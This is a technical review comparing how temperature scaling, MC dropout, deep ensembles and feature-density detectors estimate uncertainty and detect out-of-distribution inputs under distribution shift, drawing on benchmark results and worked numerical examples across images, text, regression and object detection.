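Temperature scaling corrects only the average overconfidence on the held-out data. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 4.4 between its logits on every clean image, which gives a confidence of 0.988, but it is right only 95% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.5 lowers its confidence to 0.95, which matches its accuracy. Now suppose blur cuts accuracy to 65% but narrows the gap only to 3. Confidence at the same temperature is still 0.88, and lowering it to 0.65 would take a temperature of about 4.8.

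In the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling improved calibration on photographs, but by less where the error was higher. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 60% of the single network's ECE at the median but less than 40% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, it removed 29% at the median and 21% at the upper quartile.

Temperature scaling made predictions worse on the advertising data, raising the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391 and NLL from 0.788 to 0.829. This could happen if the network was slightly underconfident on familiar examples. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would raise confidence everywhere, including on scrambled inputs where the network was already overconfident.

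*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) documents that mechanism in chest X-rays. The researchers fitted temperatures on one hospital dataset, CheXpert, and applied them to another, MIMIC-CXR. ECE did not improve consistently, and confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings they tested. They attribute the rise to temperatures below 1.

Image corruptions can have a similar effect. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that temperature scaling often worsened the calibration of transformers on eight types of corruption, including snow, brightness and pixelation. In tests on satellite images with increasing cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* found that a temperature fitted on clean images left ECE essentially unchanged.

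More elaborate corrections have not stopped calibration error from rising as corruption gets stronger. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports a steady rise on corrupted CIFAR-100 images for every method it compares, including the one it proposes, which had the lowest average ECE at every strength among methods that need no OOD examples.

One remedy is to fit the correction on corrupted data. Tomani (2021), in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, altered the held-out images before fitting and reported much better calibration under shift. The improvement depends on how closely the artificial corruption resembles the corruption in later inputs.

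### Calibration and ensembling together

Temperature scaling and ensembling can be combined. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied the combination on eight tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. The shifts were natural, such as a change of scanner, hospital or location. They trained 240 networks from scratch, using six designs and five training losses for each task, and also fine-tuned pretrained models. They did not test MC dropout, so their results can inform how best to use an ensemble but not how ensembles compare with dropout.

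Some of the training losses discourage overconfidence directly. Label smoothing moves 5% of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes equally. Entropy regularization favors predictions that are more spread out. Among networks trained from scratch with no correction after training, those that used both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two of the tasks, their ECE was about half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. With a correction such as temperature scaling after training, no loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

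For single networks, the most effective step was to include some images unrelated to the task when fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary held-out images, and gave each a target of equal probability for every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Several correction methods worked about equally well with these texture images, and one designed specifically for shift had no significant advantage over plain temperature scaling.

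The earlier two-class example shows why this improves calibration on blurred images but worsens it on clean ones. If we add 10 outliers to every 100 clean images, and the network has the same logit gap of 4.4 on them, the average target for the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.91 and the best temperature rises from 1.5 to 1.9. Confidence on the blurred images then drops from 0.88 to 0.83, closer to the accuracy of 65%. On clean images it drops to 0.91, below the accuracy of 95%. Roschewitz and colleagues found on several tasks that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar images.

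They then built ensembles from random sets of three trained networks, which, unlike a standard deep ensemble, could mix network designs. With every correction tested, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average. Fitting a temperature for each member and then averaging gave lower ECE under shift than averaging first and then correcting the result. On familiar data, averaging first was better on five of the eight tasks.

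A likely explanation is that averaging makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar images. Suppose three calibrated members are each right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.80. The confidence of their averaged prediction cannot exceed 0.80, but its accuracy is usually higher, perhaps 84%. This underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence caused by shift, unless the ensemble is recalibrated after averaging, which raises its confidence to match its accuracy.

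The same reasoning may explain why texture images often made ensembles worse, even though they were very useful for single networks. Members fitted with outliers already make less confident predictions, and averaging lowers their confidence further. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling, without outliers, to each ensemble member before averaging.

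## Which method better recognises inputs unlike anything in training?

A detector flags an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the input's uncertainty score, such as predictive entropy or disagreement among predictions, exceeds a threshold. Good calibration does not guarantee that OOD inputs score higher than familiar ones, so a method that stays better calibrated on blurred photographs may be no better at flagging a photograph that shows none of the training classes.

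### Corrupted photographs and house numbers

Zamyatin and colleagues measured both abilities on the same networks. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and compared a single network, MC dropout (rate 0.1, four stochastic passes), a four-member deep ensemble, and a four-member BatchEnsemble, a substitute that uses fewer computing resources. They tested each method on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the same photographs at the strongest level of corruption, and SVHN house numbers.

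| | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Clean images, ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Corrupted images, accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Corrupted images, ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Corrupted images, NLL | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 | 2.357 |
| SVHN, AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
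| SVHN, share accepted | 31.8% | 32.4% | 19.9% | 29.7% |

The last row gives the share of house numbers that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

MC dropout improved calibration under corruption but did not improve detection. Its 95% confidence interval for AUROC (0.875 to 0.893) lies inside the single network's (0.869 to 0.917). The ensemble's interval (0.913 to 0.935) is entirely above dropout's but slightly overlaps the single network's. The ensemble's advantage over the single network is clearer in the share of house numbers accepted. The ensemble still accepted about one in five (interval 17.5% to 22.3%), but the single network accepted more (24.7% to 38.9%).

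The ensemble's members also disagreed more. On SVHN, the average disagreement was 0.277 for the ensemble and 0.122 for dropout, compared with 0.037 and 0.022 on clean photographs. For detection, however, Zamyatin and colleagues scored each image by the highest probability in the averaged prediction rather than by disagreement, so we cannot tell from their AUROCs whether disagreement would have worked better for dropout.

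Their version of MC dropout was also unusual. They write that they trained the network deterministically and turned dropout on only for testing, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires dropout during training. A network trained with dropout might give a different result.

BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing a weight matrix W among all members in each layer. Member i multiplies W, entry by entry, by the matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ, where rᵢ and sᵢ are learned vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need about 266,000 parameters, compared with 1.05 million for four separate matrices. Sharing W leaves little room for the members to differ. Their disagreement on SVHN was only 0.010, and in a separate test on handwritten digits they had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same labels. A variant that applied the vectors directly to the convolution weights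 raised disagreement on SVHN to 0.043 and AUROC to 0.911, but accuracy on clean images fell to 93.1%. Zamyatin and colleagues note that earlier, more favorable results for BatchEnsemble came from larger networks trained for longer.

### How confidence can fall without better detection

A small example shows how dropout can lower confidence and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose four units contribute equally to the score of a two-class network, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the contributions of those it keeps. The table compares a familiar image with a score of 4 and an unfamiliar one with a score of 2, averaging over every possible choice of dropped units:

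| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence without dropout | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Confidence with dropout | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Entropy without dropout | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Entropy with dropout | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Disagreement between passes | 0.077 | 0.054 |

Dropout makes both predictions less confident, but the unfamiliar image still has the higher entropy. Dropout can't change that order in this network because it multiplies every score by a random factor between 0 and 2, with the same distribution for every image. A larger positive score therefore always gives a larger average probability, so an AUROC based on entropy would be the same with and without dropout.

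Disagreement between dropout passes is higher for the familiar image than for the unfamiliar one, when it should be lower. Scores vary more across passes when the original score is larger, as the variance formula for a linear unit predicts, and the familiar image has the larger original score.

In a real network, different images activate the units in different proportions, so dropout can change the ranking. To improve detection, it has to lower confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones that started with the same confidence. In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, dropout raised average entropy from 0.073 to 0.120 on clean photographs and from 0.480 to 0.608 on house numbers. The ensemble raised it only slightly more on the photographs, to 0.136, but much more on the house numbers, to 0.829. These averages are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because they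 don't show how the ranking of individual images changed.

### Entropy or disagreement?

In principle, disagreement should be a better score than entropy. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that entropy is high for ambiguous familiar inputs as well as for unfamiliar ones. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should get high entropy from a digit classifier, even though it resembles the training data. If every ensemble member gives the 4 and the 9 even odds, disagreement is zero and the digit is correctly scored as familiar.

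They tested this with active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. An ensemble learned faster when it selected examples by disagreement among its members than when it selected them by entropy, and the difference grew as training continued. Entropy has much less of a disadvantage on standard image datasets, because they contain few ambiguous examples.

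Entropy often does as well or better on such datasets. The first four rows below come from Mukhoti and colleagues, who used ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The last row is Xia and Bouganis's average over nine OOD datasets.

| Training data | OOD data | Single network, entropy | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
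| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Nine datasets | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.835 |

Entropy is nearly useless on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained network classifies them confidently, and disagreement between ensemble members works somewhat better. On most of Xia and Bouganis's other datasets, the individual members' predictions were too uncertain for strong disagreement. Whether disagreement works therefore depends on how the networks fail, which users seldom know in advance.

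Xia and Bouganis also tried an energy score, which uses the logits before the softmax discards their overall size:

E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Large logits give a low energy, which marks an input as familiar. A single network scored by energy had an average AUROC of 0.886, slightly above the 0.882 of a five-member ensemble scored by entropy. Averaging the energies of all five members gave 0.902. On out-of-distribution classes similar to the training classes, however, a single network scored lower with energy (0.760) than with entropy (0.782).

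Other studies reach conflicting conclusions about mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement among a method's predictions. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) calls it the more informative score for OOD detection, based on models trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found it the worst score by a clear margin in its CIFAR-10 experiments and suggests the choice of prior may be the reason.

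Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, conclude that mutual information works best for OOD detection, but they compared it only with other measures of disagreement, not with entropy. When they applied the same score to both methods, using 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the ensemble did better than MC dropout. Its AUROC was between 0.856 and 0.872 across CIFAR-100, SVHN and the scene dataset Places365, compared with 0.829 to 0.837 for dropout. With a cruder measure, which is zero whenever all the predictions favor the same class, AUROC fell to about 0.77 for the ensemble and about 0.70 for dropout. Much of the useful signal therefore came from differences in confidence between predictions that agreed on the class.

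### Unfamiliar classes that look familiar

CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles look very different from SVHN's house numbers. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, warn that testing on a single pair of datasets like this can give a biased picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, divide out-of-distribution (OOD) data into near-OOD and far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 network, near-OOD images show other objects, such as apples and bottles, while far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. Similarity is harder to define with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so *OpenOOD v1.5* groups the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how hard they were to detect.

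Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark, tested many uncertainty methods on both groups. MC dropout used 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.5, and the ensemble had ten members. These are the AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
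| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, near-OOD images were harder for every method to detect, and MC dropout trailed the single network most on these images, even with one hundred passes. The scoring may explain part of this gap. The benchmark ranked inputs by disagreement between predictions for dropout and the ensemble, but a single network makes only one prediction per input, so it had to be scored differently. The high dropout rate may also have contributed.

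On ImageNet, the ensemble's lead over the single network on near-OOD images shrank to 0.006, and temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble. The ensemble's ten members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of later training. Temperature scaling can affect AUROC because, with more than two classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

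Dropout did better in an earlier benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022). For CIFAR-10, MC dropout scored 0.873 on near-OOD images and 0.904 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.869 and 0.896 for the single network and 0.906 and 0.932 for the ensemble. Dropout's effect on detection ranges from a small gain to a moderate loss, depending on the setup. The ensemble beat both dropout and the single network on CIFAR-10 in each of these comparisons, as it had in most of Ovadia and colleagues' OOD tests.

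How uncertainty is calculated from an ensemble can matter as much as using an ensemble at all. Hofman, Damke and colleagues applied a method called the credal wrapper to the same ten networks. For each class, it takes the range between the lowest and highest probability given by any member. Uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all predictions that fit within those ranges. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 on near-OOD images and from 0.928 to 0.952 on far-OOD images, without further training.

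A detector may also have to accept damaged images of familiar things. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images to the set that detectors should accept in the ImageNet test, which made detection much harder for all the methods they tried. Zamyatin and colleagues' averages suggest that MC dropout and deep ensembles would have a similar difficulty. With MC dropout, average entropy was 0.120 on clean photographs, 0.449 on heavily corrupted ones and 0.608 on house numbers. For the ensemble, the values were 0.136, 0.593 and 0.829. A threshold low enough to catch most house numbers would therefore also reject many heavily corrupted photographs. Rejecting these photographs is not always a mistake, since both methods misclassified over 40% of them.

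### Distance and density in feature space

Entropy and disagreement are both calculated from class probabilities, which may not reflect how close an input is to the training data. Other detectors measure this closeness directly, using the features the network computes just before its final classification.

Suppose a network reduces each image to one feature, z, with values centered on −2 for class A and 2 for class B, and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier's score (log-odds) for class B is 4z. An image at z = 10 is far from both classes, but its score is 40, so the classifier's confidence is almost 1. The density of training features there is about 10⁻¹⁴ of its value at the center of a class, so a density detector would flag the image. At z = 0, halfway between the classes, confidence is only 0.5, but the density is still 27% of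 its central value. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in MC dropout, which was uncertain mainly near the boundary between two clusters.

The method of Mukhoti and colleagues, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), applies this idea to many features at once. After training, it calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for each class c, which describe a bell-shaped cloud. The density at a new feature vector z is

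q(z) = Σ_c q(c) · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where q(c) is the share of training examples in class c and N is the normal density. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar. The ordinary softmax still provides the class probabilities, and one pass through the network is enough for both.

Density fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. In the one-feature example, an image of an unknown class at z = 2 would look ordinary. Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and help keep different images apart, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch the differences between them.

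A single network trained on CIFAR-10 and using DDU scored an AUROC of 0.979 on SVHN, 0.913 on CIFAR-100 and 0.911 on Tiny ImageNet, about as good as a five-member ensemble. On ImageNet-O, a 50-layer network scored 0.594 with DDU, while the disagreement among three such networks scored 0.555. With an older design that lacks residual connections, DDU scored 0.517 and the ensemble's disagreement 0.566, which supports the DDU paper's claim that the shape of the feature space matters. The paper did not test MC dropout.

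The nearest-neighbor detector, which is simpler still, measures the distance from a new image's features to those of similar training images. In *OpenOOD*, it scored 0.905 and 0.928 on the near and far groups for CIFAR-10, almost equal to the ensemble and clearly better than MC dropout. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that it beat a five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.897 against 0.883. Ray's own method reached 0.948, but its final training step used images from SVHN, one of the three test sets, so that score is weak evidence of how well the method recognises inputs nobody anticipated.

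These detectors are less dependable on ImageNet. In Hofman, Damke and colleagues' benchmark, DDU scored slightly higher than the deep ensemble on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 (0.935 to 0.928), but well below MC dropout on near-OOD images for ImageNet (0.681 to 0.773). Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal on ImageNet, where the nearest-neighbor detector beat plain softmax confidence on far-OOD images (0.902 to 0.852) but lost to it on near-OOD images (0.711 to 0.760). One of the near-OOD datasets consists of classes chosen because they are easily confused with ImageNet's. The features of these images probably fall among those of the training classes, where neither distance nor density can distinguish them.

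## Does the ranking hold on shifts that arise in practice?

Most of the tests so far created a shift by filtering photographs or by swapping one dataset for another. In practice, data change because someone puts a camera in a new forest, a hospital uses a different scanner, or marine growth builds up on a ship's hull. Deep ensembles still outperform MC dropout on most image tasks with such shifts, but the ranking is much less stable for text, tables of numbers and the positions of objects.

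### New cameras, new years, new reviewers

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared the methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection whose shifts come from real applications. MC dropout averaged ten stochastic passes, and the ensembles had four or five members. For five of the six tasks, the researchers took a pretrained network, whose weights came from training on a related task, and trained it further. These are the results for those five on the shifted test data:

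| Task and shift | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, MC dropout | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single network | ECE, MC dropout | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new camera locations | 70.8% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.019 |
| Land use in satellite images, different years | 51.8% | 51.5% | 56.9% | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.128 |
| Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
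| Star ratings of reviews, new reviewers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Toxic comments, all groups | 91.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 42.0% | 32.6% | 41.9% | 0.353 | 0.417 | 0.349 |

On the three image tasks, the ensemble was about four to five percentage points more accurate than MC dropout, and its ECE was 63% to 86% lower. (Accuracy on the cell images is low because there are 1,139 possible treatments.) MC dropout hardly differed from a single network, except on the cell images, where its calibration was slightly worse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, by contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that MC dropout's median ECE was as low as the ensemble's.

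An ensemble can still be overconfident even when it is much better calibrated than dropout. On satellite images from the region where the models did worst, the ensemble was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of about 61%, while MC dropout was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of about 83%.

The ensemble's advantage disappeared on the two text tasks, which used a small pretrained language model called DistilBERT. Averaging several members gave almost the same accuracy as one network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that members starting from the same pretrained weights end up with nearly the same solution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the members of the image ensembles also shared pretrained weights, with only a new last layer starting at random. Shorter training is also an unlikely cause, because the networks received about 84,000 updates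 on the comments and 97,000 on the animal photographs.

MC dropout had the lowest ECE of the three methods on reviews and on comments overall. The last row of the table covers only comments that mention the demographic group on which the models were least accurate, and dropout lowered accuracy there by over nine points. Reducing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.01 raised accuracy to 39.6%, still no better than the single network. The overall figures favor dropout and don't show this loss.

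The sixth task was to estimate the wealth of areas in Africa from satellite images. The networks had 18 layers, and the ensembles had five members. Because this is a regression task, Seligmann and colleagues measure calibration by the average gap between an interval's stated probability and the share of true values inside it. This gap was 0.283 for the ensemble, 0.316 for MC dropout and 0.382 for the single network. All three were overconfident, and the margins of error of the ensemble and MC dropout overlapped.

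### Tables of numbers

The ensemble's benefit was also less clear on two small, commonly used regression datasets, Boston Housing and Energy Efficiency. On the energy data, with no shift, the ensemble's mean squared error was about a tenth of MC dropout's (0.18 against 1.78), but its intervals were much too wide, and its calibration error was over five times as high (0.270 against 0.049).

A deep ensemble for regression can become underconfident because it adds the members' disagreement to their average reported variance. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, with 0.2 from noise in the data and 0.8 from mistakes that are independent of the other members' mistakes. Averaging five members' predictions reduces the variance of the error to 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36. But if each member correctly reports a variance of 1, the ensemble adds their disagreement of 0.64 and predicts a variance of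 1.64. Its predicted standard deviation is then more than twice as large as it should be.

Seligmann and colleagues removed part of the energy data from training and tested on the gap. The calibration errors were 0.272 for the ensemble and 0.261 for MC dropout, but the results varied too much between gaps to show which method was better calibrated.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that the ranking changed from one table to the next. They removed rows with the lowest and highest 2.5% of values in two important features from the training data, then tested on those rows. This shift is designed, but it resembles a common practical problem, a case more extreme than any on record. On the California dataset, the ensemble's typical error (RMSE) rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while MC dropout's and the single network's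 both rose from 0.10 to 0.54.

Both methods became more uncertain on the extreme rows. The variance between ensemble members rose from 0.001 to 0.386, and the variance between dropout passes rose from 0.013 to 0.176. The ensemble's increase was proportionally much larger, but the ensemble also overestimated its error. Its total predicted variance averaged 0.417, more than ten times its mean squared error of about 0.03. A single network had the best calibration scores on this dataset, with and without the shift.

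On the other regression dataset, Diabetes, the methods had similar errors and tied calibration scores under shift. The ensemble's disagreement rose only from 0.000 to 0.001, and dropout's from 0.027 to 0.029. This test can't show which method gives the better warning, because the shift barely affected any of them.

### A ship and a bumper

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) provides a larger regression test. The task was to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its depth in the water, the weather and the time since its last cleaning. The training data were about 530,000 records from one ship. The researchers split the records by wind speed and date, because strong wind comes with sea conditions that the sensors don't fully capture, and the hull and sensors change over time.

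Their main score is the area under an error-retention curve. To draw the curve, they replace predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the error that remains. A smaller area is better. A method can reduce the area by making fewer errors or by giving its worst errors the highest uncertainty, so the score reflects both accuracy and how well uncertainty ranks the errors.

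| | Single network | MC dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE on shifted records (kW) | 1,985 | 1,954 | 1,928 |
| Retention area, real records | 10.97 | 10.00 | 9.52 |
| Retention area, simulated new combinations | 5.27 | 5.39 | 4.20 |

On the real records, MC dropout achieved about two-thirds of the ensemble's improvement over a single network. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which a physics model supplied the correct power for both training and testing. Malinin and colleagues drew the test input variables independently of one another, which produced combinations that are rare at sea, such as high speed in severe weather. On this test, MC dropout was slightly worse than a single network, while the ensemble improved the score by a fifth.

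The two results fit what Foong and colleagues found in small networks, where the spread of MC dropout's predictions stayed low between clusters of training data. Training data can include fast ships and severe storms but no fast ships in severe storms. Such combinations are rare on ordinary voyages, so they have little effect on the results of a test on real records.

A comparison on car-crash simulations appears to reverse the ranking. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks to predict how far a point on a steel bumper beam moves during an impact from the thickness of two steel parts. The training set had 85 simulations and the test set had five. MC dropout used 50 passes with learned dropout rates, and the ensemble had ten members.

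A band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain the true position about 95% of the time if the uncertainty is well calibrated. MC dropout's band contained it 100% of the time and the ensemble's only 42%, although the ensemble's error was lower (2.89% against 4.50%). Nine of the ensemble's ten members had converged to nearly the same solution and made the same mistakes, so those mistakes could not be detected from how much the members disagreed.

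Whether this was a test of distribution shift is doubtful. Chavare drew all 90 simulations from one sample and held out five of them, so the training set probably contains similar designs. However, the first part was meant to be between 1.4 and 2.6 mm thick, and three of the five test designs exceed that range, for reasons the paper does not explain. The individual runs give a different impression from the averages:

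| Thickness of first part | Error, MC dropout | Band width, MC dropout | Error, ensemble members | Band width, ensemble | Coverage, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 mm | 3.82% | 14.5 mm | 2.37% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 2.00 mm | 3.35% | 14.3 mm | 2.50% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 2.62 mm | 5.50% | 15.3 mm | 3.56% | 10.0 mm | 65% |
| 2.77 mm | 4.99% | 14.1 mm | 3.06% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 2.79 mm | 4.86% | 12.6 mm | 2.97% | 11.1 mm | 67% |

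Both methods made larger errors on the three thickest designs. The ensemble's band was about three to four times wider there than on the other two, while MC dropout's band was about the same width on all five. Dropout would have given an engineer a better interval for a familiar design, but the ensemble would have been more useful for deciding which designs to simulate again. Chavare attributes the ensemble's extra width to a single member that had trained badly, so it may have been luck. The test covered only five runs and one point on the beam, which is too little evidence to tell.

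### Brain scans from another hospital

Malinin and colleagues also tested segmentation, in which a network labels every point of an image. Their networks marked the brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis in three-dimensional scans. They trained on 33 scans from hospitals in France and the Netherlands, then tested on 74 from Lausanne in Switzerland, where the scanner and the people who marked the lesions were different. The ensemble had five members, and MC dropout made five passes with a high dropout rate of 0.5. The overlap score below measures agreement with the experts' markings, adjusted for the total volume of lesions:

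| | Overlap with experts (higher is better) | Retention area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, trained without dropout | 55.8% | 9.87 |
| Single network, trained with dropout | 54.4% | 9.71 |
| MC dropout | 50.1% | 7.89 |
| Ensemble | 57.5% | 7.40 |

Training with dropout lowered overlap in Lausanne by 1.4 points, and leaving dropout on during prediction lowered it by another 4.4. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the noise may have prevented the network from training properly, or that the network was too small to lose half its units. Five passes may also be too few to average out that much noise.

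Despite these losses, MC dropout had a much better retention area than either single network and came close to the ensemble's. Because it made more errors than the single networks, its uncertainty must have been considerably better at locating them. Some of this improvement may come from the scoring, which used entropy for the single networks and a measure of disagreement for MC dropout and the ensemble. Network design mattered more than either method. A single network with a transformer component, trained without dropout, scored 6.47.

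An earlier comparison by Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020), on segmentation and depth estimation, may not have tested the methods under shift. Blørstad and colleagues cite it as evidence that ensembles usually do better on unfamiliar data, but Seligmann and colleagues do not count its test data as shifted.

### Finding objects in traffic

A driving system has to recognise an object and locate it. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) measured the two abilities separately on the same images in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*. They trained networks on about 25,000 cropped photographs from American roads, each with one main object, and compared an ensemble of five networks with 20 dropout passes. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three network designs. Some tests cover only two classes instead of seven, so accuracies in different rows are not directly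 comparable.

| Test images | Accuracy, MC dropout | Accuracy, ensemble | Class ECE, MC dropout | Class ECE, ensemble | Position ECE, MC dropout | Position ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.171 | 0.299 |
| German roads, other cameras | 96.8% | 97.1% | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.182 | 0.344 |
| Real snow and rain | 93.6% | 95.7% | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.187 | 0.331 |
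| Unusual vehicles and postures | 85.4% | 91.3% | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.206 | 0.271 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 81.6% | 84.2% | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.242 | 0.269 |
| Simulated heavy rain | 69.7% | 77.5% | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.296 | 0.281 |

In object recognition, the ensemble was more accurate on every shifted set and better calibrated on all of them except simulated light rain, which is not in the table. On the hardest images, MC dropout was less accurate than a single network. It scored about four points below the single network's 89.5% on unusual vehicles and postures, and about three points below its 72.9% on images with heavy rain.

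For box positions, MC dropout was better calibrated on every set except heavy rain. These networks predict the corners of a box but give no variance, so the spread between predictions is the only source of uncertainty. In an ensemble, that spread can be far too small, as it was in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' song experiment. Dropout's spread can be adjusted through the dropout rate, which Diet and colleagues tuned, but an ensemble has no such setting.

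The trend down the last two columns is less favorable to dropout. Its calibration error for positions rose from 0.171 on normal images to 0.296 in heavy rain, while the ensemble's fell slightly, from 0.299 to 0.281. Perhaps dropout's spread was about the right size for normal images but didn't widen enough as the errors grew.

### How much does uncertainty rise when detection fails?

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, give more direct evidence about whether dropout's uncertainty keeps up with errors. They tested three object detectors on COCO-O, a set of images that show everyday objects in bad weather or as paintings, handmade items, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. They did not test a deep ensemble, so the results bear on MC dropout's usefulness as a warning but not on its rank. Detection quality is mean average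 precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. These are the MC dropout results for the tattoos, compared with ordinary photographs:

| Detector | mAP, photographs | mAP, tattoos | Rise in predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 33% |

All three detectors lost more than two-thirds of their precision. Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN but rose only modestly for the two stronger detectors. Part of this difference may come from how Müller and colleagues calculated entropy. Faster R-CNN divides its probability among the classes, whereas the other two make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and the researchers averaged the entropy of those predictions.

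Under milder shifts, entropy sometimes barely rose. In bad weather, RT-DETRx's precision fell from 0.449 to 0.393 while its entropy rose by less than 1%. Entropy also ranked some shifts in the wrong order. Faster R-CNN was less precise on sketches than on handmade objects (0.059 against 0.102), but its entropy was lower on sketches (1.31 against 1.51). These figures cover only the objects that a detector found, because a missed object has no box and therefore no uncertainty estimate.

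### What the exceptions have in common

Deep ensembles outperform MC dropout most consistently when networks classify or segment images. They were more accurate on every such shift described here, partly because dropout itself often reduced accuracy, as it did on the brain scans and the unusual vehicles. Ensembles lose this advantage when their separately trained members are nearly identical, as with DistilBERT.

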